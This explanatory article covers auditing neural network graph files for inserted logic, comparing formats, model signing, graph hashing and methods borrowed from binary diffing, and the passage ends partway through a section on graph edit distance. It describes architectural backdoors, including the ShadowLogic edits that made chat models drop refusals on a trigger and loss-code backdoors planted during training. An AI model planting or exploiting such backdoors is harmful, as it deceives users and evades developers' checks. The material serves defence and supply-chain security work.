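# Auditing Neural Network Graph Files for Inserted Logic

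## What a model graph file contains and how logic can be hidden in it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. To share a trained network or build it into a product, developers save it to a file. Some file formats hold only the weights, while others also hold the network's computational graph, which specifies the operations that turn an input into an output and the paths data takes between them. Software called a runtime can execute a file that includes the graph without the program in which the developers built the model.

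Graph files create a security problem because someone who can edit the file can add operations, which the runtime will execute along with the rest. Researchers have used small additions to make an image classifier fail, or a chatbot stop refusing requests, whenever a chosen feature appeared in the input. The models otherwise behaved almost normally. Auditing a graph file means looking for inserted logic, meaning operations that are not in the model's stated design.

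Software analysts have long compared versions of a program and searched unfamiliar programs for malicious code. Graph files are similar enough to programs that some of the same methods apply. According to the security policy of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework that began at Google, models are programs, and running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. The policy also says that there is no good way yet to detect malicious graphs, and it advises users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

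### The parts of an ONNX graph

The Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) is an open file format that lets a model built in one framework run in another. The introductory guide to ONNX uses linear regression as its example. Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of the input by a coefficient, summing the results and adding a constant. As a graph it needs two nodes:

```
input     x
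stored    a, c
node 1    MatMul   reads x, a    writes r
node 2    Add      reads r, c    writes y
output    y
```

Each node calls an operator, a named operation with a published definition. MatMul multiplies matrices and Add adds them. With features (3, 2), coefficients (10, 5) and a constant of 1, the first node outputs 40 and the second outputs 41. The stored values *a* and *c* are the weights, called initializers in ONNX.

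The file does not list the graph's edges separately, because the names imply them. The second node reads *r*, which the first node writes, so data flows from the first to the second. The ONNX specification requires that every node output in a graph have a unique name, that each node come after the nodes whose outputs it reads, and that the graph contain no cycles. A large network has the same form with far more nodes. An auditor can trace a value more easily here than in an ordinary program, where a variable can change many times, because each value in the graph has only one origin.

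Suppose the file had a third node that replaced negative predictions with zero. A designer who wants to predict house prices might have put it there. But if the stated design is plain linear regression, the node is inserted logic. The node looks the same in both cases, and the names and metadata in the file give little help in telling them apart. Node names in ONNX are optional and serve only for diagnosis, and whoever last wrote the file could put anything in the fields for the model's author and the tool that produced it.

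Nodes also carry attributes, which are constants fixed when the graph is built. The attributes of Gemm, the general matrix multiplication operator, are two scaling factors and two switches that control whether it transposes its inputs. Changing one of these alters the model's output but leaves the number of nodes, their operators and their connections unchanged, so an auditor who compares only the structure of two graphs would miss it.

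An attribute can hold another graph, which is how ONNX represents control flow. The operator If has two graphs as attributes and runs one of them depending on a condition, while Loop and Scan run a graph repeatedly. Nodes in a nested graph can read values from the graph around it by name, so a list of the top-level nodes leaves out some operations and connections. The ONNX guide describes these operators as usually slow and advises developers to avoid them where they can, so an unexplained If in a simple image classifier is worth a closer look. The absence of an If doesn't rule out conditional logic, because the standard comparison and multiplication operators can together select between two results without a branch.

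Some nodes run operations that are defined outside the graph. A model can define its own functions, which are groups of operators that the file stores once and nodes call by name. An auditor can read a function's body, but the runtime may substitute its own faster implementation. A custom operator may have no body in the file, only a name, inputs, outputs and attributes. Its implementation is then in the runtime or an added library. Even a standard operator's definition depends on the operator-set version, which every ONNX graph declares. Add, for example, has changed several times. A graph that declares version 12 uses the definition of Add from version 7, while one that declares version 15 uses the definition from version 14.

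Finally, the weights may sit in separate files. Under the specification, the main file then gives a filename and may also give a position, a length and a SHA-1 digest (a short code computed from the contents). An initializer that shares its name with a graph input is only a default value, which the calling program may be able to replace. The auditor therefore has to collect all the model's files and sometimes has to know how the application calls the model.

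### Formats compared by what there is to audit

TensorFlow's SavedModel format also carries a graph, but in a larger package. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* describes a SavedModel as a directory, with one file for the computation and a set of named entry points, one folder for the trained values, and another for assets such as vocabulary lists. TensorFlow produces the graph by tracing the developers' Python code and recording the operations, but it saves none of the Python. A SavedModel can contain several variants of the model under different tags. The guide describes this as rare, but an auditor who opened only the variant meant for ordinary use would miss the others.

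The ONNX specification defines a graph as a computation without side effects. An added subgraph (some of the graph's nodes and the edges between them) that uses only standard operators can therefore corrupt the model's output, but the specification gives it no way to affect anything else on the machine. TensorFlow, by contrast, tells users in its policy to assume that a process loading an untrusted SavedModel effectively executes arbitrary code, because the available operations are powerful enough for that. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* lists SavedModel as safe, meaning that a randomly downloaded file can't run arbitrary code, but describes its comparison of formats as personal and probably biased. TensorFlow's warning about its own format deserves more weight on this point.

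A Safetensors file stores tensors (arrays of numbers) but no graph. It begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header and then the raw numbers. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. In an example from Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation*, a tensor from the language model GPT-2 named `h.10.ln_1.weight` holds 768 numbers of 32 bits each, which fill 3,072 bytes. The name suggests a normalisation step in one of the model's layers, but the file contains no instruction to normalise anything. The loading software supplies the operations and puts the numbers into them.

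GGUF, a format for the ggml software that people use to run language models on their own machines, is similar but describes the model in more detail. The ggml specification requires a text field naming the model's architecture, such as "llama" or "gpt2", and provides further fields for settings. The format's designers aimed to include all the information needed to load a model, but the file does not contain a graph of operations, which again comes from the software. For either format, an auditor looking for inserted logic has to read the loading software's model code, because that code could contain inserted logic even if the file does not.

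PyTorch has a format that falls between a graph file and a compiled program. According to PyTorch's *PT2 Archive Spec* (2025), the archive is a zip file that holds each model's graph as readable text, along with the weights. It can also hold compiled libraries for particular processors, custom objects and sample inputs. Reading the graph shows what the exported model computes, but a runtime may well execute a compiled library from the same archive, and that library could compute something different.

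| Format | Are the operations in the file? | What else needs examination |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX | Yes, including nested graphs and local functions | Separate weight files; implementations of custom operators |
| SavedModel | Yes, sometimes in several variants | Asset files; operations that act outside the model |
| PT2 archive | Yes | Compiled libraries; custom objects |
| Safetensors | No | Model code in the loading software |
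| GGUF | No, only the architecture's name and settings | Model code in the loading software |

### Backdoors in the structure of a model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) sorts backdoors by where the attacker plants them. An attacker can poison the training data by adding examples that contain the trigger, usually with false labels, so that the network learns the hidden behaviour during training. An attacker with access to the trained model can alter the weights directly. In both cases the graph may match the designers' intended graph node for node, so even a perfect audit of its operations would find nothing wrong.

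An architectural backdoor is built into the model's structure. The attacker adds or reroutes operations so that the trigger changes the output whatever the values of the weights. A graph audit looks for this kind of backdoor.

A fourth threat often comes up in the same discussions, but it is a separate problem because it targets the computer that loads the file. Pickle, the traditional format for PyTorch weights, allows a file to run arbitrary code when somebody loads it, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns. The attack needs no trigger in the model's input and no prediction from the model. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a format that prevents this attack because its files have no executable content and cannot run code on loading. A graph file that loads safely can still contain an architectural backdoor, since every operation in the backdoor may be legitimate.

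Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) first stated the idea in general form in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. They knew of two close predecessors, one of which had injected a payload into an already compiled network. They asked whether a network's structure alone could carry a backdoor that would survive even if the user discarded every weight the attacker had supplied. They compared their structural backdoor with one planted through poisoned data and another made by changing the weights directly, and tested all three in scenarios where the user trusted the supplied model to different degrees.

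When the user simply ran the supplied model, structure gave the attacker no particular advantage. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the model with the structural backdoor classified 80.2% of normal images correctly, against 81.4% for an unmodified model. With the trigger present its accuracy fell to 10.0%, which is what guessing would achieve. The poisoned-data model fell to 10.1%. (These were the best of 50 trained models for each attack, on the reasoning that a real attacker could also choose the best.)

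The three backdoors behaved differently once the user changed the weights. In one experiment, the user further trained a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The backdoor made by direct weight changes vanished after a single pass through the new data, the one from poisoned data faded gradually, and the structural one remained. In the hardest test, the user reset all the weights to random values and trained the network from scratch on photographs of twelve celebrities. Neither weight-based backdoor had any effect after that, but the structural one still cut accuracy about eightfold, to chance level. In one example, the trigger made the network label every face as Will Smith.

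The attack was untargeted, so it could make the model wrong but the attacker could not choose the wrong answer. This was because the structure treated all the output classes alike and the attacker did not know what weights the user's training would produce. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also found that a backdoor able to survive retraining needs a direct route from the input to the output with no trainable weights along it, since training can otherwise learn to cancel the effect. An auditor can look for such a route in the graph. It is less clear how far this finding generalises. The experiments used small image classifiers, and an attacker who expects the user to run the file unchanged doesn't need a backdoor that survives retraining.

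In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated that less demanding attack on language models. They altered the ONNX graphs of two small chat models, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and tested them on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests that a chat model should refuse. The unmodified models had an attack success rate of 0%. With the altered graph and the trigger present, the rate rose to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. The researchers did not retrain the models, and a check of only the original weight values would not have revealed the change.

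A user would probably not have noticed the backdoor either. Response time rose by 1.2%, about 5 milliseconds on 400, and Schulz and colleagues describe ordinary answers as visually indistinguishable from those of the unmodified models. They report no benchmark scores for ordinary tasks, so the evidence for that comparison is thin. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives further training. They think it plausible because an earlier graph backdoor, which Bober-Irizar and colleagues put in an image network, did survive. That result may not carry over, because the earlier backdoor was designed to withstand new weights, while the one in *ShadowLogic* was added to a finished model.

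Besides producing wrong or forbidden answers, architectural backdoors can leak or manipulate one user's outputs for another user's benefit. Childress and colleagues describe work in which altered graphs did this when the server processed both users' requests in the same batch. An auditor looking only for misclassified images would have no reason to check for this.

### Where a graph can change

Childress and colleagues sort backdoors by whether they enter through a model's design, automated architecture search, or the tools that build and compile the model. For someone who has the file, the most important distinction is whether the change was made before or after the file was written.

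An attacker can insert logic as early as the design stage by publishing model code that already contains a backdoor. Developers routinely copy published code, and every file exported from this code will contain the extra operations. An auditor can see these operations, but recognising them as extra is harder. Exporting the same code again for comparison will not reveal them, because both graphs will contain the backdoor. An independent description of the architecture would help, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that even textbook networks such as LeNet-5 and ResNet circulate in several slightly different versions, all apparently innocent.

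Automated architecture search, in which software chooses the model's structure, could make backdoors easier to hide because the resulting graphs are irregular and hard to read. The direct evidence for backdoors produced this way is weak so far. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used a common search method to create backdoors, but these barely affected the model's predictions, and a few rounds of further training removed them. They suspected that the method searched too narrow a range of structures.

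Logic can also be inserted during export, when software called an exporter turns a trained model into a graph file. A compromised exporter can write operations that appear nowhere in the model's source code, so someone reviewing the source would not find them. The extra operations are visible in the file, and an auditor could expose them by exporting the same model with a trustworthy tool and comparing the two files. However, exporters also add harmless operations. For instance, ONNX does not convert between number types automatically, so a graph needs an explicit conversion node wherever two types meet, even if the designer didn't plan for one.

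After a model is exported, an attacker can download it, edit the graph and upload the result under a similar name, or replace the copy on a company's server. The attack in *ShadowLogic* is an example. According to Schulz and colleagues, ONNX has no built-in check that would reveal such an edit, and they recommend that publishers hash or sign the whole graph, not only the weights. File audits are best suited to alterations made at this stage, because an unaltered original exists, or once did, and the auditor may be able to obtain it.

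The last point at which logic can be added is compilation, when software translates the graph into instructions for a particular processor. A malicious compiler can insert logic that an audit of the graph file will miss, because the logic is never written to that file. Even without a separate compiler, the runtime can use its own implementations of operators, and these can also contain logic that isn't in the file. A PT2 archive may include the compiled code in the same zip file as the graph. An auditor can then examine it, but only as machine code, which lacks the named operators and traceable values that make a graph readable.

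## Establishing a trusted reference for the file

The same node can be part of one model's design and inserted logic in another, so an auditor first needs to know what the file should contain. The most useful source for this is a reference graph, a trusted version of the graph to compare the file against.

An auditor might get a trusted reference from three places. The publisher may have released a signed file. If the model's source code is available and trustworthy, the auditor can export the model again and compare the result with the file. The auditor may also be able to look up the graph in a registry of known graphs. Any of these references can contain a backdoor, and if the file contains the same one, comparing the two will show no difference.

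### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. An auditor who has the right hash can therefore tell whether a file is the right one. However, someone who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash beside it too. To address this, the publisher can add a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

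Since a model often consists of several files, the signature has to cover all of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a separate signature file that contains a manifest, which is a list of all the files with a hash for each, and one signature over the whole list. For a small ONNX model the contents might look like this, with invented hashes cut short:

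```
model.onnx        3f9a...
weights.bin       c07e...
tokenizer.json    81b2...
signature over the whole list
```

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how to check such a signature. The user first decides whether to trust the signer's identity. Software then verifies the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the one listed there. If any file differs, the check fails. The coalition recommends running this check right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model.

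The first step, deciding whose signature to trust, is easy to skip, but it matters because anyone can sign a file, including an attacker. IBM's *Signature verification* has users of its Granite models name the expected signer, `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, in the command that runs the check, so that a valid signature from anyone else fails. A model's name doesn't show who published it. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models. One is Meta's, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious models to demonstrate the problem.

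Publishers can sign with an ordinary long-lived key, but Maruseac recommends Sigstore, a signing service that leaves them no such key to guard. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service ties a short-lived certificate to the signer's identity and records the signing in a public log, which publishers can check for signatures they did not make.

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since a named party signed them, but not that the graph was clean when it was signed. A company that built its model from published code containing a backdoor would sign the backdoor too. An insider could also alter the model between training and signing, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI wants producers to sign as early as possible and again on publication.

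Ordinary software has already had this problem. Pearcy (2025) recounts in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that backdoored software libraries in the SolarWinds attack went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid signature. Pearcy was writing for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner and has an interest in the conclusion that users need scanning as well as signing, but the example does support that conclusion.

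A signature also doesn't show that the signer made the model. The worked example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that users check against NVIDIA's certificate. Its label, `bf16-tool-calling-fix`, suggests that someone changed something after the original release. A successful check shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but not that their graph is the same as Meta's. To check that, an auditor needs a reference from Meta.

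Signed statements can cover a model's origin as well as the integrity of its files. The Coalition for Secure AI describes provenance claims, in which a named party states that a model came from a particular process with particular inputs. Google (2023) suggested something similar when it acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. Such a claim could identify the exporter and source code used to produce an ONNX file. The auditor would then know what to re-export, although the claim is only as reliable as whoever made it.

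### Whether the check covers weights outside the ONNX file

A hash of the `.onnx` file alone may not cover weights stored in a separate file, because ONNX's *External Data* lists that file's checksum as optional. If the checksum is missing, an attacker could swap the weights without changing the main file's hash. The swap could plant a backdoor in the weights or change a constant that the graph uses in a comparison, but it could not add operations to the graph.

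If the main file does include the checksum, the main file's hash protects it, and an auditor can recompute the checksum to check the weights. The auditor shouldn't assume that the loading software does this. The checks on external data listed in the ONNX loader's source code cover the accepted fields, the stated position and length, and the file size, but don't include comparing the checksum.

A manifest of the whole directory is a better solution. ONNX does not allow a location to point to a parent directory, so the weights should be in the model's own directory or below it, where the manifest will include them. However, the person running the check can exclude paths, as IBM's command does for two Git items. An application can also tell the ONNX library to load the external data from a different directory, in which case the model may not use the signed weights.

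### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. According to Maruseac, the upload software of Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, now generates a signature, and Kaggle's servers verify it. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the signing software alpha.

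Most users are not yet protected automatically. In July 2026, Maruseac described a possible future in which frameworks such as PyTorch would check a model's signature before loading it and stop if the check failed. For now, users have to run the check themselves or trust the site they downloaded the model from.

Version 2 of the standard could help auditors more directly. At present each signature file holds a single statement, so a model that has gone through many transformations could come with dozens of signature files. The OpenSSF group plans to put all the statements into one file, including statements that one model is a quantised version of another (a smaller version with less precise numbers). An auditor could then use these statements to trace an unfamiliar file back to a well-known original. The group had not settled the format by July. One proposal put each signature on its own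 line, but then somebody could remove a signature by deleting its line.

### Hashing the file or hashing the graph

An auditor who has a model's source code cannot verify a TensorFlow SavedModel by exporting the model again and comparing hashes. Saving the same model twice in a row within one process produces different files, according to *SavedModel Fingerprinting* (Song, 2022), a design proposal that TensorFlow accepted. The files differ because TensorFlow adds an increasing counter to the names of variables and functions, and the order in which it stores the functions can vary.

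ONNX offers no guarantee either. Its files use Protocol Buffers, or protobuf, a general format for structured data. Protobuf's *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical* warns that the same data can produce different bytes after an update to the library, a change to the application or a build with different settings. In some configurations, the developers deliberately scramble the order of fields so that nobody relies on it. An ONNX file also has fields for the exporter's version and for free-text documentation, and changing either alters the file's hash but not the computation. There seem to be no published measurements of how often ONNX exporters reproduce a file exactly.

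None of this affects a publisher's signature on a particular file, because copying a file preserves its bytes, but it matters when the auditor has made the reference independently. The alternative is to hash the graph's structure after putting the graph into a standard form that leaves out irrelevant differences. Song proposes removing the counters from names and replacing variable names with standard ones before hashing. Two SavedModels with the same "program hashes" should then describe the same computation even if their files differ.

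| Harmless change | Hash of the whole file | Hash of the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Same | Same |
| Saving the same SavedModel again | Different | Same |
| Editing the documentation field | Different | Same, if the hash omits that field |
| Swapping two nodes that don't depend on each other | Different | Depends on whether the hash counts node order |
| Replacing two operations with one equivalent operation | Different | Different |

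The last row shows a serious limitation, because exporters and optimisers routinely make such replacements. A structural hash can only show that two graphs differ, so the auditor needs a graph diff to find out where.

An attacker can change anything a structural hash leaves out without changing the hash. A hash of only the operators and their connections would miss changes to attributes and weights. TensorFlow therefore computes a separate hash for the weights. TensorFlow's *tf.saved_model.experimental.Fingerprint* describes an identifier that combines this hash with three hashes of the program. The identifier omits the whole-file checksum, which is too sensitive to immaterial changes. None of the hashes in Song's proposal covers the assets folder.

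TensorFlow's fingerprint is also a poor defence against a deliberate attacker. Song designed it to track which models people use, and chose short 64-bit hashes because an accidental match would do little harm. TensorFlow stores the fingerprint unsigned in the model's own directory, so an attacker who edits the graph can recompute it. If the attacker doesn't, under the proposal TensorFlow would still load the model and only log a warning. To let users detect deliberate edits, a publisher would need to sign a longer cryptographic hash of the standardised graph.

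An auditor who makes a fresh export must also decide whether to trust the exporter. If the auditor uses the same compromised exporter as the publisher, both graphs will contain the inserted logic and their hashes may match. Childress and colleagues trace this worry to Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust", which described a compiler that adds a backdoor to programs whose source code is clean. An exporter from an independent source reduces the risk, but it will probably produce a somewhat different graph even if nothing has been inserted, and the auditor then has to explain the differences.

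### A graph that an expert checks before signing

An auditor would learn more from a signature if someone examined the graph before signing it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, proposed this to protect model training. They had developed an attack that hides in the code that computes the loss, the measure of a model's errors that training tries to reduce. The malicious code adds a second objective, so the model learns a backdoor along with its proper task. The attacker never needs to see the training data or the finished model.

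Computing the second objective takes an extra pass through the model, which changes the computational graph of the training step. In the proposed defence, an expert builds, checks and signs the correct graph, and the developers publish it with the model's code. During training, software compares the graph behind each loss value with the trusted one and requires an exact match. It must do this at every iteration because the attack can work well even if it runs only some of the time. Counting the loss nodes isn't enough, because malicious code can compute a loss without calling the usual functions.

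The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code, not the training settings or the optimiser, which updates the weights. It also assumes that nobody can tamper with the trusted graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that the defence would fail if the loss code could update the model without changing the graph, though they knew of no efficient way to do this. They built a prototype and used it to show how the attack altered the graph of one image classifier, ResNet18, but they give no error rates.

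The expert also has to notice anything wrong with the graph before signing it. Childress and colleagues cite a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a subgraph injected into a model.

This defence protects the graph of a training step, so it does not carry over directly to files exported for running a model, which normally contain only the path from input to output. The attack also leaves its backdoor in the weights, so the exported graph would look the same as a clean one. The procedure is still useful for graph files, because a publisher could have someone review the exported graph and then sign a statement that the review took place. The Coalition for Secure AI already describes signed claims that a model has a stated property, and a review's result could be recorded as one.

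### Graph hashes, public registries and continuous comparison

A hash of the complete file would change if anyone edited the graph. Schulz and colleagues end *ShadowLogic* with three proposals for detecting attacks like theirs. They call traditional checksums ineffective, which is true of checksums that cover only the weights.

Their first proposal is to hash or sign the whole graph, so any change in the connections or operator order would invalidate the signature. This is stricter than a hash of the computation needs to be, because ONNX often allows several valid orders for the same nodes, and a tool that rewrites the file in a different valid order would cause a false alarm. The strictness does no harm when checking that a publisher's file has arrived unaltered, but it would be a nuisance when comparing separate exports.

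The second proposal is a public registry of graph hashes for verified releases from companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Organisations could periodically check their local copies against it, and investigators could use it as a baseline after an incident. A registry would be particularly useful when a file has been redistributed several times and lost its original signature. However, it would need a separate entry for each converted or quantised version, because these can have different graphs. Someone would also have to decide what "verified" means. If the registry only confirms that a hash came from Meta, it provides the same assurance as Meta's signature. A missing hash may also belong to a harmless version that nobody has submitted.

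Third, Schulz and colleagues recommend continuous comparison for companies that redeploy models regularly. Each time a model passes through the company's automated release process, software would hash its graph again, compare the hash with a stored baseline and send any discrepancy to a person for review. This can catch backdoors that a search for suspicious operators might miss. The researchers disguised the condition in their backdoor as a matrix multiplication to make it harder to spot, but the added nodes still make the graph differ from the original, whatever operators they use.

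They call these checks a low-cost early warning but did not test them, so it is unknown how many harmless discrepancies reviewers would have to work through. The method also works only if the company's first copy of the model was clean.

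## Comparing two graphs with methods from binary diffing and clone detection

A graph diff lists the nodes, edges and attributes that differ between a file's graph and its reference. To produce one, software must first work out which nodes in the two graphs correspond. Matching nodes by name is easiest but unreliable, because two exporters may name the same value differently and an attacker can write any name into the file.

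Reverse engineers, who study programs without their source code, have worked on a similar problem for more than twenty years. A compiled program often has no function names, and recompiling it can change many instructions even if the source is unchanged. Binary diffing compares two compiled versions of a program to find what really changed. Analysts use it to examine patches, compare malware variants and carry their notes over to a new version of a program (Cohen, David et al., 2024, *QBinDiff*).

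### How binary diffing matches functions

The method behind the diffing tool BinDiff comes from two papers. Flake's *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects* (2004) treats a program as a graph of graphs. In the outer graph, nodes are functions and edges are calls between them. Each function has its own control flow graph, whose nodes are blocks of instructions that always run together and whose edges are the possible jumps between blocks. Recompilation changes these graphs much less than it changes the individual instructions.

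Flake's software gives every function a fingerprint of three numbers, which count its blocks, the edges between them and the calls it makes to other functions. If exactly one function in each version has a particular fingerprint, the software pairs the two. Here is an invented program with four functions:

| Function | Blocks | Edges | Calls | Called by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main | 9 | 12 | 2 | (none) |
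| parse | 4 | 5 | 1 | main |
| log | 1 | 0 | 0 | main |
| check | 1 | 0 | 0 | parse |

Suppose the new version has the same functions but no names. The software first pairs *main* and *parse*, because their fingerprints are unique. It can't yet pair *log* or *check*, which have the same fingerprint. It then searches only the functions that *main* calls. Only one of them has the fingerprint (1, 0, 0), so it must be *log*. The same step identifies *check* as the only function that *parse* calls. The software repeats this until it finds no new pairs, and the analyst examines the unpaired functions.

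On two versions of a Windows library with about 2,300 functions each, Flake's software paired 1,522 functions in about three minutes. Some of the rest may have been unchanged, because small functions often have the same fingerprint as others, and the method leaves them unmatched if their neighbours don't show which ones correspond.

Dullien and Rolles (2005) improved on this in *Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects*. (Dullien had written the earlier paper under the name Halvar Flake.) Their software can pair a function with the one whose fingerprint is nearest, as long as no other is equally near. If a programmer adds a range check to *parse*, its fingerprint might change from (4, 5, 1) to (5, 7, 1). Under the exact rule, *parse* would then have no match, and neither would *check*, which the software could reach only through *parse*. Under the nearest-match rule, the software pairs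 the old *parse* with the new one and can then match *check* too, so the analyst has only the change to *parse* to read.

Dullien and Rolles also used other clues to find the first pairs, such as functions that refer to the same piece of text. Another clue is that two functions contain the same instructions in a different order, which often happens because compilers rearrange them. To detect this quickly, the software assigns a prime number to each kind of instruction and multiplies the numbers for each function together. If a load is 3, an addition is 5 and a comparison is 7, the product is 105 in any order. After pairing two functions, the software matches their blocks and then their instructions the same way, so it can locate a change exactly.

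They tried this on two variants of a trojan called Bagle, one of which they had already analysed in detail. The software paired all but six of the functions in the new variant, and only three of the paired functions had changed significantly. It also transferred all but 10 of the analyst's 1,524 comments.

A second case is closer to an audit for inserted logic. Microsoft had patched a vulnerability without publishing the details, and Dullien and Rolles compared the library before and after the patch. They found changes in 8 of 1,655 functions, which were new checks on values from outside the program. Flake's earlier analysis of the same patch shows that a few added comparisons changed the structure of one function from 22 blocks and 40 edges to 26 blocks and 46 edges, with 21 calls in both versions.

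The method misses patches that change only a constant or the size of a buffer, because the shape of the program stays the same. Flake accepted this limitation in return for fewer false alarms. An earlier tool that compared instructions directly had marked 3 to 5% of all instructions as changed between versions, while Flake found no case where his method had marked an unchanged function as changed. He expected exceptions where a compiler restructures the code heavily, for instance by inlining, which means copying the body of one function into another. According to Flake, security patches very rarely change constants alone. The limitation still matters a great deal for models, because someone who wants to hide a change has no reason to avoid changing only constants.

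### Similarity learned from examples

Hand-made fingerprints work less well when the two programs come from different compilers or run on different processors, so researchers have trained neural networks to judge whether two functions are similar. Many of these networks turn each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learn to give similar lists to functions compiled from the same source code.

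In *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem* (2022), Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues tested ten approaches on the same data because earlier papers had used different datasets and measures. They compiled seven open-source projects with several versions of two compilers, at five optimisation levels and for three processor families. They counted two functions as similar if both came from the same source code.

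They reported both AUC and recall@1, which can give very different impressions of the same tool. AUC is the chance that a tool scores a random matching pair above a random non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the tool ranks the right function first. In the hardest task, where the compiler, its settings and the processor could all differ, two of the best networks had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.87. Their recall@1 was only 45% and 44%, although each search had just 100 wrong candidates. A system from Tencent did much better, with an AUC of 0.98 and a recall@1 of 83%, but its developers ran that test themselves on part of the data.

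Later tools perform considerably better. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, tested nine tools on more than seven million functions. With inlining switched off, a graph-based tool called HermesSim ranked the right function first in 88.5% of searches among 10,000 candidates and 83.0% of searches among 100,000. With inlining switched on, the figures were 81.4% and 75.0%.

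Shi and colleagues then examined why the tools failed, using pairs of functions compiled at different optimisation levels. The compiler had inlined different functions into the two versions in 82% of HermesSim's failures, compared with 33% of all searches. Optimisers for model graphs similarly merge neighbouring operations, so a learned matcher for model graphs might well have the same weakness, though this is an inference from results on compiled programs.

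*EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper limit, which appears when the programs being compared were written by different people. HermesSim had an AUC of 0.99 on ordinary programs compiled in different ways, and 1.00 on code that the researchers had run through obfuscation tools, which rewrite a program to make it hard to read. Its AUC dropped to 0.70 on programming contest solutions, where each person had written their own code for the same problem, and the best of the nine tools on that test reached only 0.86. Exporting a model again from its source code is more like recompiling a program. If an auditor's only reference is somebody else's implementation of the published architecture, the contest solutions may be the better comparison.

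Analysts mostly use these networks to find copies of a known function, such as one with a vulnerability, in a large collection of programs, so a good tool for this purpose should overlook small differences. An auditor needs to find a small difference between two otherwise identical graphs, and a single similarity score could stay high after somebody has inserted a few nodes. Learned similarity could help pair up parts of the two graphs, but the auditor would still have to compare the paired parts exactly. An attacker might also try to mislead the network.

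### Clone types and Simulink diagrams

Clone detectors search software for duplicated code. Programmers often copy code, and if one copy has a bug, the others may have it too. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, report that about 5 to 20% of a software system can be duplicated code.

Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, define a clone pair as two similar code fragments, under whatever definition of similarity the user chooses. The field's four standard types say how much difference to allow. They were made for source code, but each has a plausible counterpart in a model graph:

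| Clone type | Difference allowed in source code | Counterpart in a model graph |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Layout and comments | Documentation fields; the order of independent nodes |
| Type 2 | Also names and constants | Names of values; attributes and weights |
| Type 3 | Also added, removed or altered statements | Added, removed or altered nodes |
| Type 4 | Entirely different code with the same behaviour | Different operators that compute the same function |

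A graph with a few inserted nodes is a Type 3 clone of the original, but so is a graph from which an optimiser has removed a few redundant nodes. The clone type indicates how much two graphs differ, but not whether the difference is harmless. Type 2 matching also deliberately ignores constants, so it misses changes to them, as Flake's fingerprints do.

Clone detection for Simulink is the nearest precedent for comparing model files. Engineers use Simulink, a MathWorks product, to design systems such as car controls by drawing blocks and connecting them with lines. Data flows along the lines much as it does between the nodes of an ONNX graph. Alalfi, Cordy and colleagues observed in *Models are Code too* (2012) that graph-based methods were good at finding exact copies of part of a diagram but had great difficulty with near misses, which are copies with small changes. Text-based clone detectors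 for source code handled near misses well. Their tool, SIMONE, therefore converts each diagram into text in a standard form and passes it to an adapted version of NICAD, a source-code clone detector.

The standard form is meant to produce the same text for the same diagram, even when two people draw it differently. An ONNX file would need similar treatment, as it does before structural hashing, or a text comparison would report many differences between equivalent graphs.

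In *Clone Detection in Matlab Stateflow Models*, Chen, Dean and Alalfi (2014) studied a related kind of diagram, which shows a system's possible states and the transitions between them. They avoided searching directly for one graph inside another because of the computation required. They also counted two diagrams as clones if the states and transitions had the same structure, even if the labels, conditions and actions differed. This makes sense when looking for duplicated designs, but it would be dangerous in a security audit because an attack could consist only of a changed condition.

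Stephan and Cordy used clone detection to search Simulink models for antipatterns, which are known examples of bad design. Their method compares a model with a collection of these examples, so it doesn't need a clean copy of the model, but it can only find things that resemble the examples.

### Counting the edits between two graphs

Graph edit distance measures the difference between two graphs as the lowest total weight of the changes that turn one into the other. The usual changes are adding or deleting a node or edge, and relabelling a node, which for a model graph means changing the node's operator. In the simplest version, each change has a weight of 1.

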